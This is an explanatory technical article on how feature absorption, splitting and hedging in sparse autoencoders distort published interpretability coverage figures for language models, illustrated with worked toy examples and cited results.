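# How feature absorption and feature splitting distort measures of interpretability coverage

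## Sparse autoencoders and the ways their units misrepresent concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that a person can read. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a stock of thousands or millions. Each direction corresponds to one unit of the SAE, and researchers try to name the concept it represents, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences, or words that start with S. These names often fit less well than they first appear to. Some units stay off in cases that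 their names plainly cover, and others blend two concepts into one. Neither fault necessarily shows up in the usual measures of how much of the model an SAE accounts for.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron, which is a single coordinate of the activation, is a more obvious unit to study, but one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so we learn very little about the text from knowing that the neuron is active. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*.

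The usual explanation is *superposition*, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Suppose a model represents each property it tracks, called a *feature*, as a direction in activation space. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A model can therefore store more features than it has neurons, provided it can tolerate some overlap between them.

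*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours to illustrate the problem of representing more concepts than there are dimensions. It represents red, green and blue as arrows of length 1 in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. When only red is present, a readout along green or blue gives −½, and a neuron that replaces negative values with zero removes this error. When red and green are both present, the readout along each is ½ instead of 1. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, so the activation is the same as when no colour is present.

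Overlapping features interfere little with each other as long as few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often the features were absent. When features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon, so they could not each have their own neuron. They cautioned that it was very unclear what would generalise from these toy networks to real ones.

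Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent it during training, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The model's prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for either of two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues then gave up on building interpretable neurons into the model and turned to decomposing its activations after training.

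### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Write $a \in \mathbb{R}^D$ for an activation. The SAE has $L$ units, called *latents*, and $L$ is usually much larger than $D$. The full set of latents is the *dictionary*, and $L$ is its width. An encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those values:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

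The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ leaves most entries of $z$ at zero. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which works as a classifier and determines when the latent fires, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The equations don't force the row and the column to represent the same concept.

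Training adjusts all of this to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, $S$ penalises the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. No term refers to a human concept or label. The average number of latents active per token is the *L0*, so a low L0 means high sparsity.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the many variants of this recipe. Four of them recur in the research on absorption:

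- L1 SAEs use the sum of the latents' values as the penalty, which also pushes those values below the size that the best reconstruction needs.
- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ highest-scoring latents for each token and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty term.
- BatchTopK SAEs make the same selection across a whole batch of tokens, which fixes the average count and lets one token use more latents than another.
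- JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold and penalise the number of active latents directly.

The encoder in all of them is deliberately crude. Stronger but slower methods exist for finding the few directions that best make up a given vector. Bricken and colleagues avoided these partly because they feared that such a method might recover features the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder closely resembles one of the model's own layers. The argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues point out that a later paper adopted it without testing it. The first SAEs of this kind were trained on a layer of 512 neurons and had between 512 and 131,072 latents. Researchers have since trained one with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

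### Latents, features and concepts

Bricken and colleagues called the units of their SAE "features", and much of the literature still does, but the term can also refer to what the model represents. Here, a *latent* is a unit of the SAE, a *feature* is a property that the model itself represents, and a *concept* is a property as a human describes it, such as "starts with S". Shi and colleagues call the SAE's units "latents" because the method still has to establish that they match the model's features. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a change to SAE training, describes the ideal as a one-to-one mapping in which each latent corresponds to a single meaningful feature.

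Researchers have no settled definition of a feature against which to judge that ideal. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property humans can understand, would exclude structure in the data that a model may rely on but no one has yet understood. They provisionally chose the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

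*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of examples to which it applies. This matches how researchers name a latent, by reading the texts on which it fires, and it lets them measure the mismatch between a latent and a concept as the difference between two sets. It also means that a unit is polysemantic only relative to a vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues cite Cammarata's argument that a vision neuron known for responding to both cats and cars detects one shape that the two share, which people have no word for. So when a latent doesn't match a concept, the SAE may have misrepresented the model, or the human concept may have been the wrong one to look for.

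### Testing a latent against a concept

Any latent with a name can be scored as a detector of the thing named. Suppose a text contains 100 tokens that start with S, and a latent fires on 60 of them and on 5 other tokens. Its *recall*, the share of true cases on which it fires, is 0.60. Its *precision*, the share of its firings that are true cases, is 60/65, or 0.92. The *F1* score is the harmonic mean of the two:

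$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.73$$

People who label latents usually look at the texts on which each one fires most strongly. This checks precision but can't reveal poor recall, because it leaves out texts that contain the concept but don't activate the latent.

Bricken and colleagues examined both the precision and the recall of a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, which is good precision for something so rare. But in a random sample, the latent did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script latent fired on all five.

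A latent may be silent because the activation holds no trace of the concept. A *linear probe*, which is a linear classifier trained on activations with known labels, helps to rule this out. If the probe classifies a token correctly, the information was there and the latent failed to activate. A *k-sparse probe* is limited to $k$ latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) build one by training a probe on all the latents with a penalty that shrinks most of its weights, then keeping the $k$ latents with the largest weights and training an ordinary probe on those. If the score jumps when $k$ goes from one to two, the second latent holds a real part of the concept.

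A probe can succeed on a property that the model never uses, because it tests only whether the property can be read from the activation. Many properties can be read even from networks with random weights. Researchers test whether the model uses a latent through *ablation*, in which they set the latent's value to zero, run the rest of the model on the altered activation, and measure how much the output changes.

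### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Many features nest inside others, so that a *child* feature is present only when its *parent* is. For example, "is the word 'short'" is a child of "starts with S", and most words with the parent feature don't have the child.

*Feature splitting*, a term from Bricken and colleagues, happens when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a small dictionary, as when "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Their 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, a scheme that encodes data as strings of letters and digits. Their 4,096-latent dictionary had three, which together appeared to cover the same cases. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode readable text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable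 components*, a plain-language summary of the work, describes dictionary size as a "knob" that changes the resolution at which we see the model. That description may not hold in every case, because a wider dictionary can also split a latent when the training objective rewards it, even if the model has no finer structure to find.

*Feature absorption* looks similar at first. A general latent stays silent on some of its cases because a more specific latent carries the general direction there. Chanin and colleagues illustrate it with "short":

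| Dictionary | Latent | Fires on | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | "starts with S" | every token that starts with S | the "starts with S" direction |
| Ideal | "short" | "short" | the "short" direction |
| Absorbed | "starts with S" | tokens that start with S, except "short" | the "starts with S" direction |
| Absorbed | "short" | "short" | the "short" and "starts with S" directions |

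Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation for "short" perfectly, but the absorbed one uses one active latent where the ideal one uses two, so the training objective favors the absorbed one. Chanin and colleagues found this gap in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Zhang and colleagues define absorption more loosely, as any case in which the parent's latent fails to fire on part of the child's set. This is easy to compute, but it would also count a latent whose threshold is merely too high. The stricter definition requires evidence that another latent has taken over the missing direction.

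Feature splitting does not always make a dictionary harder to interpret. In another Gemma SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both latents align clearly with a probe for the letter and are easy to describe, and anyone who wants all the L tokens can combine them. For some purposes, separate latents are even more useful.

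Absorption has no such visible sign. The "starts with S" latent keeps its plausible name and clean top examples, so a reader has no reason to check whether it fires on "short". The latent that fills the gap is labelled as a detector for that one word, which is accurate but omits the spelling information it also carries. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to track cities in the United States but stays off for New York and Detroit. A user could repair either gap after finding it, but the exceptions can't be predicted from the label, so finding them requires an independent list of true cases.

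*Feature hedging* arises when a dictionary is too narrow to give each feature a latent. In their smallest experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on activations built from two features, the second of which appeared only alongside the first. The latent's direction mostly matched the first feature but included the second about a quarter as strongly, because this mixture lowers the average reconstruction error. Ideally, it would have matched only the first. Hedging mixes features in both the encoder and the decoder, whereas absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder direction unmixed but alters its encoder so that the latent fails to fire in some cases where its feature is present. Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, and narrowing it does the reverse. A merged latent may not always be a fault, however. Shi and colleagues observe that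 a model may itself merge correlated features, in which case a latent that also merges them describes the model correctly.

A *coverage figure* is any number offered as the share of a model's activations, behaviour or concepts that an interpretability method accounts for. The absorbed dictionary in the table has the same reconstruction error as the ideal one and a lower L0, so the two score equally on reconstruction alone, and the absorbed dictionary scores higher if the measure also rewards sparsity. This toy case shows that a dictionary can, in principle, score well on coverage while its latents are poor detectors of the concepts in their labels. Shi and colleagues conclude from their survey that high reconstruction and interpretability scores can coexist with poor recovery of known features. How often this happens in real models, and how large the gaps are, matters most for uses that need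 a latent to fire every time its concept appears. *A is for Absorption* lists the detection of bias and of deceptive behaviour among these uses.

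## What the published coverage figures count

The meaning of a coverage figure depends on what it is a share of. Researchers have published shares of the variance in a model's activations, of its prediction loss, of its training compute, of the latents in a dictionary, of the concepts on a list, and of the influence that flows through a graph of the model's computation. One kind of figure can't be converted into another, and the same SAE can score 97% on one and 10% on another. Few of them depend on whether a latent fires each time its concept is present.

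### Explained variance

Explained variance compares the SAE's reconstruction error with the ordinary spread of the activations:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\hat{a}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\bar{a}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation, so an SAE that always returned the average would score 0 and one that reconstructed every activation exactly would score 1. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average.

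*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that each of its three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Because this lower bound is the same for all three, it doesn't show how much the extra latents helped. Many of the extra latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest, which leaves roughly 1 million and 12 million live latents. A 32-fold increase in width therefore gave about 11 times as many live latents.

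Widening the dictionary further may never bring explained variance to 100%. Shi and colleagues reproduce a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B. With $L$ latents, the unexplained share of variance is $0.186 + 2.708\,L^{-0.317}$. On this curve, explained variance is about 75% at 131,072 latents and never exceeds about 81%, although this ceiling is an extrapolation beyond the widths that Engels and colleagues measured.

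Unless the directions with the most variance are also the ones that matter to the model, even a high value would not show that concepts can be read. Shi and colleagues describe two results that count against this assumption. Braun and colleagues found that the highest-variance direction at one site had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token, yet an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for it, compared with two in an SAE they trained to preserve the model's outputs.

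Gurnee and colleagues found the reverse case in 2026. They split a model's vector for a concept into a small component, built from directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, and a remainder. The small component held about 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the matching component of another concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Shi and colleagues found no replication of this work, which used proprietary models.

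Explained variance also gives little weight to rare features. A feature of size $m$ that is present on a share $p$ of tokens adds about $p(1-p)m^2$ to the variance. If its squared size is a tenth of the total variance and it appears on one token in 10,000, an SAE that omitted it would lose about 0.001 percentage points of explained variance.

### Loss recovered and equivalent compute

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. To test whether an SAE preserves what the model needs for prediction, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and record the new loss. They then compare it with the loss after an ablation that removes the activation's information:

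$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for the 4,096-latent dictionary of their one-layer model, using an ablation that set the model's neuron activations to zero. A related score replaces the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the originals.

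The choice of ablation can change the score considerably. Suppose a model's loss rises from 2.00 to 2.24 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. If zeroing the activation raises the loss to 10, the SAE recovers 97% of the loss. If substituting the average activation raises the loss only to 5, the same SAE recovers 92%. Researchers use both methods, and Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across them.

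Gao and colleagues chose a more demanding yardstick in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They asked how much training compute would produce a model as weak as the one with the SAE inserted. If $L(C)$ is the loss of a model trained with compute $C$, the figure is

$$\frac{C'}{C}, \quad \text{where } L(C') = L_{\text{SAE}}$$

Inserting an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report similar figures for Pythia 160M, a small open model, in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. Inserting one SAE raised the model's loss to roughly that of a checkpoint trained on 10% of the data. They add that this estimate is imprecise because the checkpoints' losses don't fall steadily during training.

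These numbers look much worse than the usual values for loss recovered, but they can describe the same reconstruction. Suppose a model's loss is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.05. Removing 90% of the compute then raises the loss by 12%, from 2.00 to 2.24. The SAE in the earlier example, which recovered 97% of the loss, has an equivalent compute of 10%. The compute figure is probably more informative, since a model with a zeroed layer is a very weak baseline. However, the damaged model may not have the same abilities as a smaller model with equal loss.

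Neither figure measures individual latents. The later layers receive only the sum $\hat{a}$, so two dictionaries that produce the same sum have the same loss, even if their latents differ. Shi and colleagues report that, on models trained to play board games, the type of SAE that recovered more loss was not the type whose latents best matched the state of the board.

### Latents rated interpretable

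Another figure gives the share of latents that have a good label. If a researcher samples $n$ latents and gives latent $i$ a score $s_i$, the figure is the share of the sample whose score reaches some threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : s_i \ge \tau\}$$

Because people can't label millions of latents by hand, a language model usually writes each label from examples on which the latent fires. The same model or another one then uses the label to predict where the latent fires in new text. In detection scoring, the model classifies passages by whether the latent fires on them. The research group EleutherAI reported an average balanced accuracy of 76% for its labels. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the success rates on firing and silent passages, so guessing gives 50%. For less active latents, accuracy could drop below 40%.

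For each of four latents, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the label described the text that produced about 1,000 activations. Strong activations consistently matched the labels, but weaker ones did so less often. The essay *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that a name such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives a "false sense of security", because most of the latent's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by arguing that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour. That is a fair defence of the label as a summary of what the latent does, but a monitor that treats any firing as a detection would still be wrong most of the time.

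The denominator in these figures is the number of latents, which may have little to do with the number of concepts in the model. If a dictionary splits one concept into ten readable latents, they count as ten successes. Including dead latents also changes the denominator, almost tripling it for the 34-million-latent dictionary.

### Why the scores rarely include missed cases

Automated scores penalise poor precision much more than poor recall. Suppose a concept is present on 1% of tokens, and its latent never fires without the concept but misses a fifth of its cases. Out of 10,000 tokens, 100 contain the concept. The latent fires on 80 and is silent on the other 9,920. Only 20 of the silent tokens are misses, or about 0.2%. For a concept with frequency $p$ and a latent with recall $r$ and perfect precision, this share is

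$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

So a random sample of 100 silent tokens contains about 0.2 misses on average, and about four in five such samples contain none. An evaluator would need to sample roughly 1,500 silent tokens to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

On a test with 100 firing and 100 silent tokens, a model that applied the correct label perfectly would have an expected balanced accuracy of 99.9% for this latent. Even if the latent missed four-fifths of its cases, the expected score would be 99.6%.

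Longer samples are somewhat more likely to include a miss. Paulo and Belrose computed detection scores from 100 positive and 100 negative samples, and such samples are usually whole passages. If each passage has 32 tokens and the misses are spread evenly, about 6 of 100 silent passages contain one. That would lower balanced accuracy by about 3 points, which would be hard to notice when the average label scores 76%. For a concept that appears on one token in 10,000, the 100 passages would contain only about 0.06 misses on average.

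Rare latents cause a further problem when the evaluator doesn't deliberately include examples on which they fire. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither, so a label that mentions only Socrates would appear perfectly accurate. So would any other label that led the evaluator to predict that the latent never fires in the sample.

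A proper test of recall has to start with text about the concept and check whether the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues reported that this was difficult at scale because it requires an unbiased way to produce such text. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent on every example. This is good evidence that it responds to the bridge across languages, but the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is about the easiest case to test.

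### Replacing latents with their labels

If labels fully described latents, a person could discard the SAE's encoder and predict every latent's activations from its label. Gao and colleagues tried a simple form of this on GPT-2, using text patterns as the explanations. Loss was lower for wider dictionaries and for dictionaries with fewer active latents. EleutherAI then tested labels written in ordinary language on an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B.

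To measure how many active latents the model needs, the team first kept only some of them in the reconstruction, using 100 sequences of 64 tokens, and measured the damage to the model's predictions. Fewer than half of the active latents, chosen from the strongest, were enough to recover much of the loss. With only 20%, the KL divergence was of the same order of magnitude as with the full SAE. When the team picked latents at random instead, they needed most of them. The full SAE, which already damages the model's predictions, was the upper limit in this comparison.

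Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, had to identify from labels which latents were active on the last token of a 32-token text. It identified 42% of the active latents when the labels came from examples at all activation strengths, and 34% when they came only from the strongest examples. A model almost nine times larger reached 44%. Telling the smaller model how well each label had scored in earlier tests raised its share to about 58%.

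That may be enough to produce coherent text, because the predictor usually identifies the strongest latents. But the team made the task easier when they measured the effect on the model's predictions, by using the true activation values and ignoring latents that the predictor wrongly marked as active. The predicted values correlated with the true ones at only about 0.1 to 0.2.

Latents wrongly predicted to be active are an even larger obstacle. Only about 50 of the 131,000 latents are active at a time. A predictor that correctly classifies 90% of the inactive latents still marks some 13,000 as active by mistake, and EleutherAI estimates that it would have to classify 99.9% to 99.99% of them correctly. A stricter threshold did not solve this. About 170 latents per token were predicted to be active with over 99.9% confidence, and these included a truly active one only 1% of the time.

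Paulo and Belrose carried out the full replacement on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used a *transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. They rescaled the predicted latent activations so that each latent fired about as often as it should. When they simulated every latent from its label, the loss rose almost as much as when they set the transcoder's sparse output to zero. Without the rescaling, they could not simulate even 20% of the latents while preserving the model's performance. An SAE on the same layer gave similar results.

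This test is much harder than detection scoring, and it shows that labels with a respectable average score can still be nearly useless as substitutes for the latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to labels that are too broad. But a latent that fails to activate on cases its label correctly covers would produce the same kind of error, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

### Concepts on a known list

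A more direct figure begins with a list of concepts and gives the share that have a latent:

$$\frac{\text{listed concepts with a latent of their own}}{\text{all listed concepts}}$$

In their analysis of completeness, Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London when asked. But they found latents for only about 60% of them, or roughly 19 of 32, in their largest dictionary.

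They also found that a concept's frequency in the training data largely predicted whether it had its own latent. They estimated that for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens to have its own latent, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents, around 85 times as many as their largest dictionary had.

An SAE with no latent for a particular borough might still represent it through several broader latents, such as one for London and one for local government. A borough that has its own latent counts as covered whether that latent fires on every mention of the borough or only on some. The result also applies only to the chosen list, and London boroughs are unusual in that everyone agrees on which places belong on the list.

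Board games provide a longer list of properties to test, with a correct answer for every case. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues report, trained SAEs on a model that predicts chess moves. Their *coverage* score is the best F1 that any single latent achieves on each board property, averaged over the properties. Unlike the borough figure, it falls when a latent misses cases. The best SAEs scored 0.48, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98, so the activations contained the information but single latents captured it poorly.

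Karvonen and colleagues also combined all the latents that detected a property with at least 0.95 precision, and counted the property as present if any of them fired. This reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85. One would expect this improvement if many latents were precise but each fired on only some of a property's cases.

### Paths through attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two further figures in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a paper on tracing a model's computation on a single prompt. They replace parts of the model with a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose latents can contribute to several later layers, and draw an *attribution graph* of how the active latents affect one another and the output. Unlabeled *error nodes* represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

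The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the input tokens without meeting an error node. If $I_{\text{input}}$ is the influence along such paths and $I_{\text{error}}$ is the influence that comes from error nodes, then

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{I_{\text{input}}}{I_{\text{input}} + I_{\text{error}}}$$

The completeness score examines single steps instead of whole paths. Let $w_v$ be the influence of node $v$ on the output, and $e_v$ the share of its incoming influence that comes from error nodes:

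$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v\,(1-e_v)}{\sum_v w_v}$$

On an 18-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Separate transcoders for each layer of the same total size scored 0.37 and 0.78.

The replacement score improved much more than completeness. Most of the difference appears to come from shorter paths, which have fewer chances to include an error node, rather than from much better reconstruction at each step. The average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. If each step avoids an error node with probability equal to the completeness score, a whole path avoids them with probability $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for separate transcoders and $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the cross-layer one, close to the published replacement scores.

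These scores count a path through any latent as explained, even if the latent has a misleading label or none. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They described this as their own judgement and said it was difficult to quantify. Their estimate is less precise than a replacement score but closer to what most readers would take "explained" to mean.

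### Reconstruction in place of a concept list

Most of these figures stay the same under absorption. The table shows what happens to each in the earlier example of "short", where absorption leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

| Figure | Published value | Effect of the absorbed case |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | at least 65%, Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | none |
| Loss recovered | 79%, one-layer model (Bricken and colleagues) | none |
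| Equivalent compute | about 10%, GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | none |
| Average detection score of labels | 76% (EleutherAI) | almost none |
| Listed concepts with a latent | about 60%, London boroughs (Templeton and colleagues) | none |
| Average best F1 over a list | 0.48, chess (Shi and colleagues) | falls |
| Replacement score | 0.61, 18-layer model (*Circuit Tracing*) | little or none |

The figure that falls requires a list of concepts and a correct answer for every case. Zhang and Wang face this problem when they try to state what an SAE should achieve overall. They want its latents to form a basis of *atomic interpretable units*, basic parts that people can use to explain a model's outputs. They derive five requirements: each concept has only one latent, every concept has a latent, each latent has only one concept, no latent is dead, and few latents are active at a time.

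The second requirement is completeness, which they estimate from reconstruction error. They reason that no one has a list of the concepts a language model represents, and that an SAE can't be a complete basis for explaining activations it can't reconstruct. Poor reconstruction is indeed evidence that something is missing, and the measure doesn't require anyone to choose which concepts to look for. But good reconstruction doesn't establish that the SAE is complete, as the example of "short" shows.

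Zhang and Wang present the measure as a proxy. They checked it against explained variance and another measure of reconstruction on 610 SAEs, and all three ranked the SAEs almost identically, so the choice of measure hardly matters. But this agreement can't show that a better reconstruction covers more concepts, because all three measures compare the same activation with the same reconstruction.

They take a more novel approach to labels, grouping latents by *dominance* (the average share of total latent activity that each one contributes) and asking a language model to rank three texts by how strongly a latent fires on them. The model gave the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with one time in six for guessing. The gap is small and was not significant for two of the seven SAE types, but it suggests that a simple average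 over latents slightly overstates how well people can interpret the ones that contribute most. Most of the texts are ones on which the latent fired, so the method is no better than detection scoring at finding missed cases.

Zhang and Wang also describe *feature sharding*, a fault that reconstruction error can't detect, in which two latents add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample, but only 7 times together. Adding either latent's direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active made the same word more likely, by similar amounts. Among pairs of latents with closely aligned directions, 21.5% fired mostly at separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly where the other also fired,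 which is compatible with absorption but doesn't establish it.

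## Theory of why sparse training absorbs, splits and merges

The sparsity penalty in an SAE's training loss favors absorption, and the reconstruction term favors hedging. Both effects appear in examples small enough to work out by hand.

### One parent and one child

Let the perpendicular unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the directions of a parent feature and its child. The parent is present on 25% of inputs. The child is present on 5% of inputs, always together with the parent. So the input is the zero vector 75% of the time, $f_1$ 20% of the time, and $f_1+f_2$ 5% of the time.

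A faithful dictionary has one latent per feature and uses the feature's own direction in both the encoder and the decoder. An absorbing dictionary keeps $f_1$ as the decoder direction of its first latent but gives the second latent the direction $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the length at 1. These encoder weights, with no bias terms, are enough to make it work:

$$e_1 = f_1 - f_2, \qquad e_2 = \sqrt{2}\,f_2$$

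When the child is present, the two parts of $e_1$ cancel and the first latent stays at zero. The second latent takes the value $\sqrt{2}$, and the decoder returns exactly $f_1+f_2$.

| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latent values on $f_1$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latent values on $f_1+f_2$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Expected L1 cost | 0.20 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 × $\sqrt{2}$ ≈ 0.271 |
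| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Recall of the parent latent | 100% | 80% |

Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is about 10% lower for the absorbing dictionary. The absorbing dictionary's parent latent still has perfect precision.

The damage can be much worse. Suppose the parent has several children that never occur together and that jointly cover 90% of the parent's cases, or 22.5% of all inputs. If each child has its own absorbing latent, the parent latent fires on only the remaining 2.5% of inputs. Its recall is 10% and its F1 about 0.18, while explained variance is still 100%. The L1 cost falls by 28%, from 0.475 to 0.343, so the incentive to absorb grows as the parent latent's recall falls.

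If the child latents covered every case, the parent latent would never fire. The dictionary would then contain only narrow latents, which is feature splitting, so in this example splitting is the limiting case of absorption.

### Absorption in trained toy models

The arithmetic shows that a dictionary with a lower loss exists, but not that training finds it. Chanin and colleagues tested this in *A is for Absorption* with almost the same numbers. They placed four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, one present on 25% of inputs and three on 5% each, and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million samples. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could appear only alongside the common one, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

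They also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. Their proof follows a path from the faithful dictionary to the absorbing one, along which a number $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1:

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the decoder directions. Reconstruction is perfect at every $\delta$. If $p_{10}$ is the probability that the parent appears alone and $p_{11}$ the probability that both appear, the expected L1 cost is

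$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2-\delta)$$

It falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. With the numbers above, it drops from 0.30 to 0.25, which is lower than 0.271 because the proof lets the second decoder direction grow longer than 1. SAEs with an L1 penalty normally prevent this, since they could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening the decoder directions to match. If we rescale $d_2$ to length 1, the cost becomes

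$$p_{10} + p_{11}\left(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)$$

This also falls all the way to $\delta=1$. The constraint reduces the saving from 0.05 to 0.029 but doesn't change the conclusion.

An L0 penalty gives a different incentive along the same path. The parent latent counts as active until $\delta$ reaches 1, so a small step towards absorption doesn't reduce the penalty. Even so, Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. They used 12 features, with the parent present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and the other ten features on 15% of inputs each. On average, 2.14 features are present per input, but the SAE could use only two latents, too few for the faithful dictionary to reconstruct everything. An absorbing dictionary needs only 1.90. The experiment therefore doesn't show how strongly such an SAE would absorb if it could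 use more latents per input.

### Partial absorption

Real features probably vary in strength from one text to another. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's size vary around 1, the parent latent no longer always switched off completely, which they call *partial absorption*. With parent and child both at size 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22. When the parent's size dropped to 0.75, its latent did not fire.

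The rescaled formulas give these values for $\delta \approx 0.78$, since $\sqrt{1+0.78^2} \approx 1.27$ and $1-0.78=0.22$. Full absorption would add the same amount of the parent direction every time the child appeared, whatever the parent's actual size. With partial absorption, the parent latent can supply the difference when the parent is stronger than the absorbed amount. It can't correct the reconstruction when the parent is weaker, because it can only add to it.

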